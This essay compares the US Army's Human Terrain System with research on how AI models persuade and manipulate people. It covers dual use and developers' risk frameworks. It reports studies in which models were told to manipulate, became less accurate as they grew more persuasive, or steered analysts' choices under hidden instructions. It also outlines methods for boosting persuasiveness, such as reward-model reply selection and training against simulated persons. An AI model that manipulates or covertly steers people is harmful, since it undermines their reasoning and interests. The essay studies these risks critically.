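# The Human Terrain System and what it teaches AI developers about research on persuasion and vulnerability

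## Background: the Human Terrain System and AI research on influence

The Human Terrain System (HTS) was a US Army programme that placed civilian social scientists with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2014. They studied the local population and reported their findings to the brigade's commander. "Human terrain" is military shorthand for the people who live where an army operates. The American Anthropological Association, the main US professional body for anthropologists, disapproved of the programme within its first year, and scholars, soldiers and journalists argued about it until the Army closed it.

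Social scientists now also work for companies that build large AI models and for public bodies that test them. They run experiments to measure how far an AI system can change what people believe and do, and some study which kinds of people it influences most easily. They work outside the military, but like researchers in the Human Terrain System, they give knowledge about a population to an organisation that can act on that population.

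### How the Army came to want social scientists

HTS grew out of a failure to stop improvised explosive devices, the home-made bombs, often hidden at the roadside, that insurgents relied on after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By December 2004 these bombs accounted for half of all US military casualties. The first remedy was armoured vehicles, for which Congress approved $572 million in October 2003, but they gave little protection against a blast from the side, and insurgents could always build a bigger bomb. These figures come from Christopher Sims's *The Human Terrain System* (2015), a study for the US Army War College that draws on more than 20 interviews with people who ran, staffed or criticised the programme.

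The alternative was to find the people who made the bombs, which meant knowing who sheltered, paid and supplied them. Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist with a Yale doctorate who worked for the Defense Department, became the best-known advocate of this approach. She opened her 2005 *Military Review* article, *Anthropology and Counterinsurgency*, by observing that senior defence leaders had spent two years calling for cultural knowledge of the adversary. In a second article that spring, she argued that Iraq's insurgents turned to their tribes for money, men and help in escaping, so understanding those ties would give the Army another way to defeat the bombs.

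The Pentagon tried a database first. McFate and Andrea Jackson, a researcher at a defence contractor, helped design a laptop tool that would show commanders the tribes, factions and leaders in their area. The task force for countering roadside bombs put $1.2 million into it and tested it in Iraq's Diyala province in 2005. The tool failed because the Iraqi researchers who supplied the data did not report their findings accurately, and brigade staffs had no time for another database. Steve Fondacaro, the Army colonel who led the task force in Iraq, concluded that a commander needed people on the staff who would go out, ask questions and recommend what to do. McFate and Jackson had reached much the same view. In the summer of 2005 they proposed a dedicated Pentagon office that would do fieldwork in war zones, advise commanders and train troops, at a cost of about $6.5 million in its first year.

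A State Department unit, the Army's civil affairs command and the Marine Corps' intelligence arm all turned the idea down before the Foreign Military Studies Office, a small Army research group at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, took it on. That office wanted teams to build up long-term research for an open database. Fondacaro wanted them to serve the brigade directly and shape its plans, and his version won. The research was therefore used in officers' immediate decisions, and much of the later dispute over HTS follows from that choice.

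The office's staff introduced HTS in *Military Review* in 2006 by comparing it with CORDS, the American pacification programme in Vietnam. Critics remembered CORDS for its link to the Phoenix Program, which gathered information on suspected Viet Cong supporters in order to capture or kill them. Fondacaro told Sims that the comparison was inaccurate, and that HTS had tried for years, without success, to make people forget it.

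Histories of HTS usually explain it as a product of counterinsurgency doctrine, the theory that an army beats insurgents by winning over the population around them. Sims thinks the bombs mattered more, and the program's funding supports his view. If the doctrine had created the demand, several agencies should have competed to pay for HTS, but only the counter-bomb office paid. Doctrine does help explain what came next. In December 2006, two months before the first team went out, the Army published a new counterinsurgency manual in which it told commanders that they could not succeed without understanding the people around them.

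### The first team

On 12 June 2006 the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, formerly the counter-bomb task force, approved HTS and provided $20.4 million for a two-year trial of five teams, two in Afghanistan and three in Iraq. It released half the money that August and the rest once the programme could show progress. Fondacaro, newly retired from the Army, became programme manager, and McFate directed the social science. Fondacaro wanted the two years to learn how to recruit, train and deploy such teams, which nobody had done before.

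The plan gave each Human Terrain Team five members. A team leader, a research manager and a "human terrain analyst" would come from the military or the reserves. The other two would be academics with at least a master's degree. One would be a cultural analyst, an anthropologist or sociologist fluent in the local language, and the other a regional studies expert. Very few people in the United States combined that training with knowledge of a particular Afghan or Iraqi district and the fitness to live on a combat base, so the programme could seldom assemble the team it had planned.

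The trial's sponsor set four objectives. Teams were to give the brigade cultural information, preserve that knowledge when one unit replaced another, archive it, and help the commander adapt operations to local culture. Sims notes that none of the objectives mentioned interaction with the host population, whose culture was the subject of the work.

The first team joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division at a base in Khost province, eastern Afghanistan, on 7 February 2007. A brigade has about 3,000 soldiers. This one already had civil affairs troops, who repaired wells and roads, and psychological operations troops, who delivered messages to the population. The new team's distinct task was to gather information and report directly to the brigade's planners.

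In Helmand province in 2011, Ryan Evans, an HTS civilian, was crossing a wheat field with a British patrol to avoid mined footpaths when an Afghan man began shouting at them. He said the British had urged farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies, and now they were trampling the wheat. A soldier might record the man as hostile and miss what a social scientist is there to notice, that the patrol's safety drill was undermining the government's farming policy.

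Commanders received this kind of observation as reports, briefings and advice on plans. In Khost the team helped calm tribal feuds by explaining who was quarrelling with whom. During an operation in neighbouring Paktia province in 2007, an HTS anthropologist noticed an unusual number of poor widows, whose sons were under pressure to earn money by fighting for the insurgents, so officers set up job training for the widows. The same team's interviews that summer also helped the brigade plan Operation Maiwand, an offensive to drive the Taliban out of a district in Ghazni province.

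The brigade's commander, Colonel Martin Schweitzer, credited the team with reducing his unit's combat operations by 60 per cent. That figure made the programme's reputation, but it was one officer's estimate, given to a newspaper, with no comparison brigade. Roberto González, an anthropologist and long-standing opponent of the programme, wrote in CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015) that HTS staff also gathered intelligence and took part in psychological operations, and that at least one employee supported interrogations in Afghanistan.

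### Growth, cost and closure

The trial was meant to last two years but lasted about two months. In April 2007, before anyone could have known whether the first team worked, the US command in Afghanistan asked for more teams in an urgent needs statement, a formal declaration that a unit may fail in its mission or lose lives unless it gets a particular capability quickly. A similar request came from Iraq. US Central Command, which ran both wars, wanted five teams in Baghdad by August and 26 in all. Sims credits Schweitzer's praise with setting off the expansion, but the praise appeared in print in October, half a year after the first urgent request.

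Fondacaro said of the months that followed, "We were building this plane in flight." The programme might have found enough social scientists for five teams among reservists and Defense Department civilians, but it needed to staff twenty-six, so it turned to contractors, who hired in a hurry. An assessment that Congress had ordered arrived only in 2010, when, by González's account, HTS employed more than 500 people.

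| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A cultural database fails in Diyala; McFate and Jackson propose a dedicated office |
| June 2006 | The counter-bomb office approves $20.4 million for five trial teams |
| February 2007 | The first team arrives in Khost |
| April 2007 | Commanders' urgent requests begin and overtake the trial |
| 2010 | Staff numbers peak; Fondacaro and McFate leave |
| 2011 | The last team leaves Iraq |
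| September 2014 | The programme ends |

The HTS budget for fiscal year 2012 was $135 million, more than six times the original grant. González puts the programme's total cost at more than $725 million, much of which went to two contractors, BAE Systems and CGI Federal. He calls it the most expensive social science programme in history. Between May 2008 and January 2009, three of its civilian researchers died of injuries from attacks in the field.

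HTS ended on 30 September 2014 with so little publicity that González had to write to the Army the following year to confirm it. The most obvious reason was the withdrawal of troops from Afghanistan. The last teams came home in 2014, and no other command would pay for them. González also cites other reasons, including newspaper investigations of mismanagement, a hostile congressman, and the disgrace of General David Petraeus, the programme's most powerful patron. He adds that Pentagon planners had come to prefer phone records, sensors and predictive models to anthropologists' fieldwork. The Army kept a small successor office with one officer, three social scientists and two technical staff.

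### Who studies AI's influence on people, and why

Research on AI and influence has no single founding date or budget, but Google DeepMind, an AI developer owned by Google's parent company, has documented its own work in some detail. In April 2024 its researchers published a framework for the subject in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024). They argued that one was needed because a chatbot, unlike an advertisement or a leaflet, can answer back and keep a conversation going for a long time. The company then began to test its models on people. It reported results in the model card for Gemini 3, the document issued with the model to describe its abilities and risks. It published the methods in March 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which describes nine studies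 with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India.

The procedure in those studies is typical of the field. A participant rates a belief about public policy, money or health on a scale from 0 to 100, then discusses it with a chatbot for at least five exchanges. The researchers have secretly told the chatbot which side to argue for and, in one version, to use manipulative techniques. A comparison group reads information cards instead. Everyone then rates the belief again and decides whether to commit to certain actions, one of which involves real money. The difference between the groups measures the model's influence.

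Other developers have published less on this question. Akbulut and colleagues list Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose public documents have, since 2024, referred to harmful manipulation or something similar. A reference in a model card is much weaker evidence than a described experiment, and it doesn't show how many social scientists a company employs or what else they measure.

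The largest public body doing this research is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists "Human Influence" as a risk area, and the institute's posts under that heading run from September 2024 to June 2026. One project tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Anna Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the team's findings, put the total number of participants at nearly 100,000 and divided influence into deception, persuasion and "relationship-seeking", or an AI system's attempts to bond with its user.

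University researchers make up the rest of the field. In *AI Behavioral Science*, Matthew Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave a name to the study of how AI systems and people affect one another. They want outsiders to measure some of these effects, because for-profit companies design many of the systems and do not bear the harms that fall on everyone else.

The organisations give three main reasons for the work. The one they give most often is safety testing. Developers want to know before release whether a model can manipulate people, and AISI wants governments to know too. A second reason is to inform decisions about how a product should behave. For example, AISI has surveyed the public on whether a chatbot should express emotions or disclose that it is not human. A third is to understand users. AISI has asked, for instance, whether people who take advice from chatbots on health or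 relationships end up better or worse off.

These are protective aims, and there is no reason to doubt that the researchers hold them. HTS had a protective aim too, since its supporters said that better understanding would reduce deaths among civilians and soldiers. Stated aims are therefore not enough to settle the comparison, and two details in AISI's agenda make it worth pursuing. One of the institute's studies aims to identify groups of people who are more susceptible than others to deception by AI, a step required both to protect those people and to target them for exploitation. The institute also shares its research with AI developers and national security partners, and says that it cannot publish all of its methods.

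### Persuasion, manipulation, persuadability and vulnerability

Four words recur in arguments about this research, and people often use them loosely.

**Persuasion** is any attempt, honest or dishonest, to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. Akbulut and colleagues divide it by how it works. In *rational persuasion* the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons, and the attempt succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. A pharmacist who shows a customer that the cheaper tablet contains the same drug at the same dose is persuading rationally, since the customer can check both labels and is still free to buy the expensive one.

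**Manipulation** is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. A car dealer manipulates a customer by falsely claiming that another buyer is coming in an hour. On Google DeepMind's account, this is wrong even if the car is good and fairly priced, because the lie was meant to stop the customer from thinking it over. The company's researchers call this *process harm* and separate it from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the trick works and leaves the person worse off. The definition excludes threats, because coercion removes a person's options instead of distorting how the person weighs them.

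Sound argument is easier to distinguish from manipulation in a definition than in an experiment. When a participant's rating changes after a conversation that mixed sound arguments with manipulative ones, researchers cannot tell from the change which kind caused it. Akbulut and colleagues accept this limit, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They count manipulative techniques in the transcripts separately.

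**Persuadability** is how far a given attempt can move a given person or group. Suppose two neighbours hear the same case for a new bus lane. One has never thought about it and is persuaded, while the other drives that road every morning and is not. Gausen explains that an argument's effect depends on who the person is, what they already believed and the setting in which they hear it, so persuadability is not a fixed trait. This is why AISI runs trials with people rather than simply having a computer grade the arguments.

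**Vulnerability** is a trait or circumstance, such as distress, dependence or youth, that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. A recently widowed man is vulnerable in this sense if he lends money to a friendly stranger on the telephone because the calls are his only conversation all day. A doctor who changes a prescription after reading a good trial is highly persuadable on that point but not vulnerable, because the change does not go against the doctor's interests. AISI uses the word more broadly, for the susceptibility anyone may have to open attempts at persuasion or deception, one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot, and influence too subtle to notice.

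HTS teams ran no persuasion experiments and did not use the vocabulary of AI research on influence, but in the field they often learned the same kind of thing about what makes people open to influence. For example, the widows of Paktia needed income, which made their sons easy to recruit. Anyone who knew this could offer job training or wages for fighting.

### The question

Critics objected to many features of HTS. It hastily recruited scholars through contractors and made them part of the force that would use their findings. Its researchers questioned people while soldiers stood nearby, and they could not control what a brigade did with the answers. Some of these features are specific to war, but others could arise wherever an organisation studies people over whom it has power. Which features caused HTS's ethical problems, and which of those recur at AI developers?

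## Dual use in research on persuasion

The observation that led officers in Paktia to set up job training for widows could equally have helped an insurgent recruiter or an intelligence officer looking for informants. Knowledge of this kind is dual use, as is most research on influence, whether an army or an AI developer pays for it.

### What counts as dual use

Knowledge produced for one purpose is **dual use** if it can serve a harmful one with little further work. Without the limit on further work, the term would cover nearly everything, including street maps, which burglars can use. US government policy on biological research similarly covers only work that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

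Misuse of a research finding is harder to stop than misuse of a product. If a fraudster has a chatbot write letters to pensioners, the company that runs the chatbot can close the account. But nobody can withdraw a finding about which letters pensioners fall for, and fraudsters can use it with any chatbot or with pen and paper.

Ordinary applied research is used only for its intended purpose, though people may object to that purpose. A supermarket that tests two shelf layouts to sell more biscuits, for example, uses the result to do just that. Much of what HTS did was applied research in this sense, as when a team found out for a commander which families were feuding. The work became dual use when a team meant its answer to help with mediation or job training and the brigade could also use it to plan a raid. Adapting the answer for that second use took very little work, because the same brigade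 ran both the aid and the offensives.

The same finding can be more or less dangerous depending on who holds it. An anthropologist's finding about Pashtun widows is less likely to lead to harm in an article in a university library than in a briefing to a brigade's planners, who could act on it directly.

### Why a persuasion result is unlike a dangerous virus

Biologists had their best-known argument about dual use in 2011, after two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between ferrets through the air. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus might one day cause a human pandemic. A US advisory board feared that someone would copy the work and asked the journals to leave out the methods, but dropped its objection the following spring. Even with the methods, an attacker would have needed the virus, a secure laboratory and years of training, all of which governments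 can monitor.

Persuasion requires no such materials. In the largest AI persuasion experiment so far, the most effective instruction researchers gave a chatbot was one that anyone could type, telling it to argue with plenty of facts and evidence.

An outsider does lack an audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a persuasive model can't reach people if messaging platforms keep it away from them. Few people would spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a machine unless a survey company paid them. Finding an audience is therefore hard for a propagandist who starts from nothing, but much easier for an AI developer, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

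The other difference is in what gets measured. A toxicologist who tests an antidote reports how many animals survive, which doesn't help anyone make the poison. A persuasion trial reports how many points people's opinions moved, and a high number is a danger to a safety team but a good result to a campaign manager. The ferret experiments were partly similar, since easier spread was both the finding and the threat. But an AI developer can also use the persuasion score as a target for training the next model, and researchers have already done this to find out how well it works.

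### What the experiments found

Google DeepMind's nine studies compared two versions of its Gemini 3 Pro model, both with a hidden goal. The researchers explicitly instructed one version to manipulate, using eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt and false urgency. They gave the other no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. About a third of the participants used each version, and the rest read information cards, which also favoured one side.

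A second AI model then counted manipulative techniques in the public policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the version given only a goal.

The extra manipulation added surprisingly little influence. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On finance, the manipulative version did better on only one measure, strengthening a view the participant already leaned towards. The chatbots were least effective on health, where the version without the instruction to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs less than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of mind, and attacks on outsiders with more, but these correlations are too rough to show which techniques work.

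Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure manipulation and its effects separately. A computer can easily count manipulative tricks in a transcript, but measuring their influence takes thousands of people, and results from one place may not hold in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive by making models as persuasive as they could. This was AISI's 19-model project on political issues, carried out with several universities and later published in *Science*. The researchers measured the effect as the difference, in points on a 100-point scale, between the final ratings of people who talked to a persuading model and those of people who had no such conversation.

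Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, could matter more. The team used 56,283 conversations, for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, to train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which reply would shift the listener most. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and the reward model picked one.

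This raised the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download, by 2.3 points on average. The persuasive effect of the smallest, a version of Meta's Llama, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Someone with a modest computer could do the same without any AI developer's permission. A simpler method, having models imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, brought no clear gain.

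The team also tested eight strategies by varying the model's instructions. Telling it to supply facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3). Some techniques that campaigners regard highly, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

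The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. But when the team told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate and no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* offers a likely explanation for the loss of accuracy, which is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of good ones and uses weaker material.

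The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared the fact-heavy method with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited ordinary survey workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, and professional street fundraisers, and offered top prizes of £1,000 to all but the survey workers. The debaters chose the issues and had eight paid hours to prepare. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

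| Persuader | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't help them significantly. With no limits on speed or length, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from volume.

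The last experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence.

These effects had faded when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The team could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and it found no detectable effect on donations. A single conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but the effect of many conversations is unknown.

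All of these participants knew they were discussing a contested subject. Anthropic tested a less noticeable kind of influence on professionals who were busy with another task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts use the company's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code for its user, to judge whether a farm advice programme was worth expanding. The work involved four technical choices on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. The agent had to argue for that option honestly. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that it also had to change its recommendation if the data clearly supported the other option.

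The analysts sided with the agent on 86 per cent of these choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they explained their decisions afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

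The study has limitations. Both options were defensible, so an analyst lost little by agreeing, and some may have agreed without being convinced. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be chance. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had begun. Still, a few lines of hidden instructions settled most of the technical choices in a piece of professional work, and the analysts mostly didn't mention it.

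### From a finding to a harmful use

Publication is the simplest route, and psychology has a notorious example. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could easily have avoided. Seligman called this *learned helplessness* and developed it into an account of human depression, which therapists used to help patients.

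After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA hired two former Air Force psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, to design its interrogations. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, they reasoned that a prisoner reduced to helplessness would cooperate. The CIA paid their company $81 million. In 2002, Seligman lectured on how captured Americans could resist torture, to a military audience that included both men. He later said that the use of his work horrified him.

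Mitchell and Jessen needed a published idea and a client, but no secret data, and the idea didn't have to be correct. The Senate committee concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get information, and in 2016 Maier and Seligman announced that their original theory had the mechanism backwards. Animals respond passively to prolonged shocks by default and have to learn that they have control.

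Persuasion researchers have begun to withhold some of their data. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues released their analysis code and 24 sample conversations but withheld the remaining transcripts, under an AISI policy. The policy is meant to protect personal data and to stop others from training persuasive models on transcripts that record how much each person's views changed. The 2025 team had built its reward model from such material, which shows that the risk is real. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has published its testing materials and says it aims to release its data as well.

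A developer can build a finding into its own product without waiting for publication, and it already has the audience that an outsider lacks. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows how small the change to the product might be. Participants chose between two index funds, one of them plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Learning that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome made no difference to participants' choices.

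Design choices can also make a product more persuasive without anyone planning it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the 2025 team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Its claims were also much less accurate. As far as outsiders can tell, the two versions differed only in their post-training. OpenAI may have been aiming for something else, such as a more helpful or talkative assistant. Gausen has a related concern about training models on what users prefer in the short term. In AISI's longer trials, people increasingly sought AI companionship while enjoying it less.

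The third route is sale to a campaign or a state. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used data from 58,000 volunteers to show that a computer could infer private traits from what people "liked" on Facebook. It could tell Democrats from Republicans 85 per cent of the time. They warned that companies and governments could use the method on people without their knowledge. The following year Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, gathered data for a similar purpose through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it had reached the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that went on to work for Ted Cruz and Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race.

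It is doubtful that this won any votes. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used standard methods and that some of its own staff were sceptical of them. Personalisation also had only a tiny effect in the 2025 persuasion experiments, although those tested conversations, not advertisements. Still, millions of people had lost control of their data. Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL Group, also sold its services to governments, and the US State Department hired it to study the audiences for Islamic State propaganda. That work was close to what HTS teams did, but it didn't require going to the country concerned.

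AI systems now offer buyers a persuader that answers each person individually, which Cambridge Analytica could only advertise. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. When the 2025 experiments appeared in *Science*, AISI saw little evidence of large-scale malicious use of such systems. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public.

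In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies that measure persuasion therefore already have a military customer. The department described the work as AI agents for its missions and did not mention influence operations, so the contracts are not evidence that anyone has sold it AI for persuasion.

### Practising on a simulated person

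Experiments on people are slow, and the 2025 persuasion study took five months even with online recruitment. A program that responded to arguments the way people do would remove this delay and create a fourth route to harmful use.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built such a program to find out where in a conversation beliefs change. They first asked human participants to rate their belief after every message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others shifted a good deal early on and then went part of the way back.

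The simulated person consists of a *Bayesian network*, which is a set of linked beliefs with a probability attached to each. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. If the probability of that belief rises, so does the probability of the main claim. The researchers built networks for 27 claims, typically with three or four linked beliefs each.

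Every message from the persuader goes through three steps. First, a language model splits it into separate arguments and records which beliefs each one concerns, whether it supports or undermines them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A mathematical rule then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on the argument's relevance and on the simulated person's character, since the researchers make some targets respond only to logic, others only to emotion, and others only to authority. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

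The rule in the middle is there because an ordinary chatbot is a poor stand-in for a person. Moore and colleagues had a deliberately stupid persuader repeat a single sentence saying that the claim was true or that it was false. In one case this raised a chatbot playing a human target from 3 per cent belief in the claim to 92 per cent, while a real argument from a strong AI model barely moved it. The network-based target was less gullible, and the stupid persuader ranked last of the six tested on it. An AI judge scored the network-based target's conversations at 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 64 for the chatbots. However, the network's advantage in reproducing the reactions of particular individuals was so slight that the team treats it as a pilot result.

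Training a model to persuade a simulated person is straightforward. The developer has the model write many messages, measures how much each one changes the simulated person's belief, and adjusts the model to favour whatever worked best. This can run for millions of conversations with no human participants, and so with no consent forms or ethics committee. Current simulators are poor enough to offer some protection, because a model trained on a bad one learns tricks that fail on people, like repeating the same sentence. Better simulators will remove that protection, but they will also make it easier to check a new model for manipulation before anyone talks to it. It is hard to see how researchers could get that benefit without also making it easier to train models that manipulate people.

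Moore and colleagues acknowledge that work on persuasion is dual use. They recommend that anyone who trains models this way limit the strategies a model may use and keep a human in charge. They also put the code online under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost any purpose.

### Does measuring persuasion protect people?

Most researchers in this field would answer that ignorance is more dangerous. AISI argues that understanding how AI persuades lets people identify the real risks and design safeguards instead of speculating. Some of the premises of this argument are better supported than others.

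It assumes that AI systems will become persuasive whether or not anyone measures their persuasiveness. This is right for general persuasive ability, which rises with the size of a model and rose sharply in an update to GPT-4o that may have had nothing to do with persuasion. But it is less clearly true of specialised methods. A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply exists only because somebody collected the conversations and trained it.

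The argument's strongest premise is that experiments reveal something simpler checks would miss. DeepMind's researchers couldn't have learned how much their model influenced people by counting its manipulative replies. Anthropic couldn't have learned how much the agent influenced the analysts by asking them, because most left it out of their accounts.

The premise that the results help defenders more than attackers is harder to support. An attacker can use a finding immediately by copying a prompt or a training method, while ordinary people can do little with it. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and coaching debaters on the AI's methods did not let them match it. Earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Developers control the defences that look promising. They could train models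 to be accurate when they argue, or limit how much a model says at once on a political subject, since the AI's lead over expert humans disappeared when it was held to human speed. These measures would not affect a small open model running on someone's own computer.

However, the benefits are real when the developer cooperates. One version of the chatbot misled investors, but another helped them, and a small charity could use the same fundraising method as a fraudster. The protective argument therefore depends mostly on whether developers act on what they measure.

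### What developers do with the results

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules on catastrophic risk that covered four categories: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The company promised not to release a model that still scored above "medium" in any category once safeguards were in place. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o low in every category except persuasion, where the model was barely medium.

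In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework. Under the new criteria, a risk had to be able to kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The harms of persuasion mostly build up slowly and across many people, so they could hardly qualify. OpenAI said it would handle them through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures deal with customers and individual replies. None of them replaces the score at which the company had to hold a model back, and the protective argument needs that link between measurement and action.

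Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its own rules on severe risks. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro that autumn and reported that the model had not reached the threshold. It deserves credit for publishing its methods, but the threshold refers to severe harm on a large scale, which no experiment can ethically cause. Akbulut and colleagues measured small donations and choices between imaginary investment funds. The company still has to judge how large an effect in such a study would indicate severe harm outside it.

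European law adds some outside pressure. The EU's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. OpenAI agreed to assess this risk for European regulators three months after dropping it from its own framework.

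None of these rules forbids a model to argue for a political position when a user asks it to. Between October 2025 and May 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did so for Hackenburg and colleagues, in conversations with strangers who did not know whether they were talking to a machine. There are good reasons to allow this, since charities and honest campaigners make the same request. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. But signatories send their full risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to reduce the risk. The public may therefore never learn whether a persuasion result has delayed or changed a model.

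## Recruiting social scientists

If the public cannot see what an AI developer does with a persuasion result, the researchers who produced the result are the people best placed to object to a harmful use. Whether they object depends partly on what they know and care about, and therefore on whom the developer hired. A team of only statisticians will probably catch a badly drawn sample but may not notice that a finding about lonely users could be used against them.

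HTS relied heavily on its recruits' judgement, because it mostly left research ethics to each team and its members. Sims concluded that researchers could protect the people they interviewed, but only if they wanted to. Jennifer Clark, a social scientist who served in Iraq and later worked on HTS's ethical standards, told him that plenty of teams "went to the dark side". Sims found few signs of this, but added that people who had done unethical work would probably not admit it.

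### How HTS hired

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which oversaw HTS, already used the defence company BAE Systems as an all-purpose contractor. It did not invite rival bids before giving BAE the job of finding recruits, and the contract paid no bonus for good ones. David Zacharias, who managed the work for BAE in 2008 and 2009, estimated that about 80 per cent of interviewees were accepted. Green (2015), a former HTS human resources manager, writes in *Turnaround* that many recruits had no interview at all and describes the early hiring standards as "minimal to nonexistent".

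Nobody had defined the social scientist's job. HTS managers gave BAE a list of degrees they thought counted as social science, including anthropology, sociology, social psychology, cultural geography, political science and area studies. They also wanted field experience, but a degree is much easier to check. Zacharias asked Sims how anyone chooses a social scientist, then said, "I don't know and neither did they." Anthropologists were harder to find than other candidates, so the search, he said, "turned into a social science hunt".

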